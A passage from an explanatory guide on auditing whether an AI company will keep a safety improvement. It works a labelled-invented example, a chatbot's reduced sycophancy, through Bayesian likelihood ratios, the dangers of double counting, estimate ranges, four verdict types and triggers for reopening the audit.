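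The auditor can learn more by offering a way round the company's objection. If the company is worried about leaks, the auditor could read the results on a company computer and take away only notes the company has checked for secrets. Suppose 20% of robust companies would refuse both the original request and this offer, compared with 60% of the others. The likelihood ratio for the two refusals together is 0.33, which lowers the estimated probability that the company is robust from 25% to 10%. The auditor shouldn't also multiply by the earlier ratio, because 0.33 already accounts for the first refusal.

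If a company hands over nine experiments and withholds a tenth, the nine may be accurate and still mislead the auditor. The auditor should therefore first ask for an index of all the experiments, then choose which results to read.

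## A worked audit from claim to verdict

Quillmere and all the figures about it are invented. In March, the company updated its chatbot, Quill, and announced that Quill would now tell people the truth instead of flattering them. The following January, a group of its business customers hired an auditor to find out whether the change would last. The customers paid for the audit, and Quillmere agreed in writing that the auditor could disclose anything the company withheld.

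The announcement is too vague to test, so the auditor restates it as the claim that the default consumer version of Quill has been sycophantic in about 10% of conversations since 2 March, down from 25%. The auditor confirms the fall by testing saved copies of both versions with hidden prompts. The auditor must still judge whether Quillmere would keep the lower rate for two more years if daily users stayed 2% lower as a result.

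Quillmere had kept a small random group of users on the old version, so the effect of the change is easy to estimate. From March to June, when flattery was a popular complaint, people with the new version came back slightly more often than that group. At the end of June a rival released a warmer chatbot, and from July to December the new version had 2% fewer daily users than the old one would have had. Most of the people who left weren't paying, so Quillmere lost only about 0.3% of its revenue. No court or regulator was taking an interest, and the auditor judges that the penalty for bringing back the old version would have been smaller than this loss.

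The auditor starts at 40%, between the 25% for a typical promise and the 50% for a confirmed improvement, because the fall in sycophancy is real but Quillmere could undo it in an afternoon by editing Quill's instructions.

### What each finding adds

The auditor multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each finding:

| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
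| Starting estimate | | 0.67 | 40% |
| Quillmere kept the improvement while it was profitable | 1.05 | 0.70 | 41% |
| Quillmere kept it for six months with 2% fewer daily users | 3 | 2.10 | 68% |
| Quillmere rejected another safety measure that would have cost 0.5% of revenue | 0.4 | 0.84 | 46% |
| Quillmere's policy has an exit clause tied to competitors | 0.7 | 0.59 | 37% |

The six costly months move the estimate most, and their ratio takes some work to justify. The earlier ratio of 4.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.2) assumed the cost was certain. Here the auditor relies on four facts: the tests measured sycophancy properly, the two groups of users differed only in which version they had, managers had seen the 2% figure, and no hidden penalty explains their decision. If the auditor is 96% sure of each, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all four hold is 0.96⁴, or about 85%. If any of them fails,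 the six months tell us no more than a profitable period would. The ratio becomes

(0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.95) ÷ (0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.9) ≈ 3.

Because these four facts matter so much, a second firm repeats the comparison of the two groups from the raw data. It gets the same result, which is partly why the auditor is 96% confident.

The ratio of 3 covers all six months together. *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* (2014) points out that when we are unsure how probable an observation is under a hypothesis, it matters whether the same unknown applies to every observation. If Quillmere's managers never saw the 2% figure, they probably missed it in every month. An auditor who treated each month as a separate observation with a ratio of 1.5 would get a combined ratio of 1.5⁶, or more than 11.

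The rejected measure was a pause after two hours of continuous conversation, which staff had proposed for users who seemed to be growing dependent on Quill. The auditor guesses that managers would refuse it with a probability of 0.32 if the sycophancy improvement is robust and 0.8 if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 0.4. The exit clause lets Quillmere relax its limit on sycophancy if a leading competitor's product "makes it impractical". Careful companies write such clauses too, so the clause is weaker evidence than the refusal, with a ratio of 0.7.

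### Counting one worry twice

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the findings are independent both when we assume the improvement is robust and when we assume it isn't. The minutes of Quillmere's product committee cast doubt on this. The committee refused the pause and approved the exit clause at the same meeting, citing fear of losing users to the warmer rival for both decisions.

Suppose 85% of companies that refuse such a pause out of this fear also write the clause, whether or not their improvement is robust. The probability of seeing both is then 0.32 × 0.85 = 0.272 if the improvement is robust and 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68 if it isn't. The ratio for the pair is 0.272 ÷ 0.68 = 0.4, the same as for the refusal alone. The clause therefore adds no evidence beyond the refusal, and the estimate stays at 46% instead of falling to 37%.

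*A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in criminal investigations, recommends combining correlated pieces of evidence and judging them as one. In an appendix to *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science*, Fairfield and Charman (2018) show that accidentally entering a fact twice does no harm if the calculation is done properly, because "X and X" means the same as "X". But an auditor who finds one fact in two documents and gives it a separate likelihood ratio each time will overcount it.

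Related findings can also be stronger together than apart. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) gives the example of two independent witnesses who tell the same unusual story. Either could be lying, but two liars would be unlikely to invent the same odd details. If Quillmere's minutes had shown that the committee wrote the clause to bring flattery back once the press lost interest, the combined ratio for the two findings should have been well below 0.28, the product of their separate ratios. The auditor has to read the minutes to know which way to adjust.

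### Why the answer should be a range

The figure of 46% looks more exact than it is. This table changes one judgement at a time and leaves the others alone:

| Change | New estimate |
|---|---|
| Count the exit clause as separate evidence | 37% |
| Be 90% sure of each of the four facts about the cost, instead of 96% | 37% |
| Be certain of all four | 56% |
| Give the rejected pause a ratio of 0.7 instead of 0.4 | 60% |
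| Start from 25% | 30% |
| Start from 50% | 56% |

A fair summary is that the chance is between 30% and 60%, though changing several judgements at once could push it outside that range. Most of the 46% comes from the auditor's starting estimate, a guess of 40% made before seeing any internal records. The findings nearly cancel out, together multiplying the odds by only 1.26. A customer who reads "46%" might wrongly suppose that months of investigation had produced that number.

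Similar problems arise when engineers try to quantify their confidence that an AI system is safe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took part of an argument about cyberattacks and gave each of its seven components an illustrative probability. Multiplying these probabilities gave 20% confidence in the conclusion. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts to find a lower limit, gave zero. For 95% confidence in the conclusion by either method, they would have needed about 99.3% confidence in every component. They found it hard to produce credible numbers but thought the attempt improved the argument.

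Disagreement over the ratios is a good reason to do the arithmetic. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) accepts that the probabilities in this kind of research "cannot be unambiguously specified", and says one use of the method is to find exactly where two people disagree. If Quillmere objects to the result, it can say which ratio it would change. For example, it might argue that 0.4 is too harsh for the pause, and the table shows that accepting this argument would raise the estimate to 60%. To stop either side from choosing ratios that suit its conclusion, the auditor should write down a ratio for each possible result before opening the records.

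### Keeping one measure and rejecting another

Quillmere's objection has some force. The company accepted a 2% loss of daily users to reduce flattery, which cost it 0.3% of its revenue, but refused a pause that would have cost 0.5%. A company willing to pay up to 0.4% of its revenue for either improvement would have made both decisions. They look inconsistent only if the 2% is compared directly with the 0.5%, which is a share of revenue rather than of users.

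The harms also differ. Managers may have believed that flattery misleads millions of people but that a pause would only annoy the heavy users it was meant to help. The auditor should ask what evidence they had at the time, since a manager who had read a good trial of the pause can't claim to have been unaware of its benefits.

The people deciding may also differ. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive and one responsible officer judge whether risk assessments are adequate, while a board committee helps oversee model safety and an outside trust can elect most of the board. One body might protect a measure that another would have abandoned. The auditor keeps the ratio at 0.4 mainly because the same committee made both decisions at Quillmere. If the finance department alone had refused the pause, 0.7 would have been easier to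 defend.

Real companies can also drop one safety commitment and keep another. In a single week of February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally and refused the Pentagon's terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* attributed the first decision to competition. An open letter from some Google and OpenAI employees, quoted in OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026), said the Pentagon was trying to get their employers to accept what Anthropic wouldn't, so a rival might have taken the work. President Trump then announced that the Pentagon would stop working with Anthropic, according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026). People who saw only one of Anthropic's two decisions would have reached opposite conclusions, depending on which one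 they saw, about whether it would give up its principles for business.

### Four verdicts

The auditor's verdict should describe one improvement and name what has kept it in place. Four are enough for most cases. The model wording below fits Quillmere in different imaginary circumstances:

| Verdict | When to use it | Model wording |
|---|---|---|
| Kept at a cost up to a stated size | The company knew the cost, and no outside penalty was large enough to explain its choice | "Quillmere kept the improvement for six months while it reduced daily users by 2%, or revenue by about 0.3%. We have no evidence about larger costs." |
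| Kept because of a named outside rule | A law, court order or contract requires the improvement and someone enforces it | "A court order requires the improvement until 2031. We do not know whether Quillmere would keep it after that." |
| Dependent on a named interest | The company weakened the improvement when that interest faded, or its records show that it would | "Quillmere kept the improvement while business customers asked for it and weakened it two months after they stopped." |
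| Untested | The improvement has never cost the company anything, or the auditor couldn't establish the cost | "The improvement is real, but it has been profitable since launch. We cannot say whether Quillmere would keep it at a loss." |

The current verdict is that Quillmere kept the improvement for six months despite losing up to 2% of daily users, or about 0.3% of revenue. The auditor also forecasts a 30–60% chance that the improvement would survive two more years if the loss of users stayed the same. These statements are compatible because the verdict covers what Quillmere did and the forecast covers what it will do. They belong in the same paragraph because many readers will remember only one of them.

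"Untested" will probably be the most common verdict for new improvements, and companies will dislike it, though it isn't a criticism. Auditors of large platforms in the European Union can already say that they don't know. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) lets them rate compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and requires them to explain why when they can't reach a conclusion with reasonable confidence.

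The same regulation shows how a single verdict on a whole company can mislead. One negative conclusion about any legal duty makes the overall opinion on those duties negative. Compact reports that in the audits published in late 2025, 19 platforms received negative opinions, one a positive opinion with comments and one a fully positive opinion. Yet KPMG (2026) classed 79% of the opinions in its analysis of that cycle as positive and only 6% as negative, apparently because it counted the duties separately. The two sets of figures are compatible, because if an audit covered 40 duties, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.94⁴⁰, or about 92%. A strict overall rule makes sense for a regulator that wants every duty met, but parents and customers can learn very little from the result about the particular protection they care about.

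### When to reopen the audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every audit finding should state the conditions it rests on and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet agreed how large a change should trigger a new review of an AI system. For an audit of whether an improvement will last, a sensible trigger is any event that could substantially change the cost of keeping the improvement, the outside penalty for dropping it, or who decides whether to keep it.

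New advertising changes the cost. Quillmere currently earns almost nothing from free users, which is why losing 2% of its daily users costs it only 0.3% of revenue. Suppose it begins to sell adverts, and they come to supply a quarter of its revenue in proportion to daily use. The same loss of users would then cost

0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 0.3% ≈ 0.7% of revenue,

which is more than the 0.5% that managers refused to pay for the pause. The old verdict doesn't cover a cost of this size. Such a change can come quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's advertising at $1 billion a year less than 200 days after launch, and by October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had used it. An audit of ChatGPT's sycophancy from 2025 would already need reopening.

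A stock market listing gives a company new owners and usually more public financial targets. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), that the real test would come if the public benefit "becomes costly". The trust that can elect most of Anthropic's board may protect the company's safety measures from shareholders. But ordinary investors can do little if the trust neglects its job. Sharma explains that outside shareholders can enforce the trust's terms only if they hold at least 10% of a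 defined class of votes for a year and throughout the lawsuit. However, a listed company has to publish more about its finances, which should help the auditor estimate costs.

If Quillmere lost a lawsuit and a court ordered it to limit flattery, the auditor would change the verdict to "kept because of a named outside rule". The auditor should also review the verdict if Quillmere won, since winning may remove the penalty.

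Rivals release models too often for the auditor to reopen the audit each time. Quillmere's auditor should wait for a release that takes users away or that managers cite under the exit clause. OpenAI's "code red" in late 2025 would have qualified. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* attributes it mainly to Google's Gemini, whose monthly users had grown from 450 million in July to a reported 650 million in October.

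A change of leadership matters most when one person has been protecting the improvement. A sale can also end that protection, even if the directors oppose the buyer. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders, whatever they thought of him as an owner. A public benefit corporation might have had to weigh other considerations.

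On returning, the auditor should start from the old estimate and adjust it only for what has happened since. If Quillmere kept flattery low through six months of advertising, and the auditor again judged the ratio to be 3, the estimate would rise from 46% to 72%.

### Common errors and how to spot them

A company that promises to delay dangerous models gives up nothing until it delays one, but auditors often count the announcement itself as a cost. The sign of this error is that nobody in the finance department can say what the promise costs. Sharma suggests that before a launch, boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills, the obligations to customers and the effect on executives' pay. If Quillmere had done this, the auditor would have a figure. If no budget, forecast or bonus changed after the announcement, the auditor should record a cost of zero.

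Another error is to treat any reversal as bad faith. Suppose Quillmere lets sycophancy rise from 10% to 13% because the March version had become cold towards people in distress. A company that cared about its users might well do that. An auditor has probably made this error if the report includes the date of the reversal and the commercial pressures at the time but omits whether the original measure worked and what replaced it. Auditors can avoid this error by asking how likely a well-meaning company would have been to do the same thing.

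Auditors also generalise from one behaviour to the whole company, as when a verdict calls Quillmere "trustworthy" or "cynical". Quillmere's conduct over flattery is weak evidence about how it protects children or guards its models against theft. Brundage and colleagues warn of a related mistake, judging a whole system or organisation by a part examined in isolation, which they call an abstraction error. Companies can tighten one rule while loosening another. Gizmodo reports that in autumn 2025 OpenAI was adding parental controls and prompting people to take breaks from very long conversations at about the time it announced that it would relax some other restrictions.

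The easiest way to find double counting is to write the source of each finding beside its ratio. If two rows cite the same meeting, memo or witness, the auditor should judge them together, as with Quillmere's pause and exit clause. The opposite mistake is to merge findings merely because they agree. Two engineers who share an office but reach the same conclusion from separate experiments have provided two pieces of evidence.
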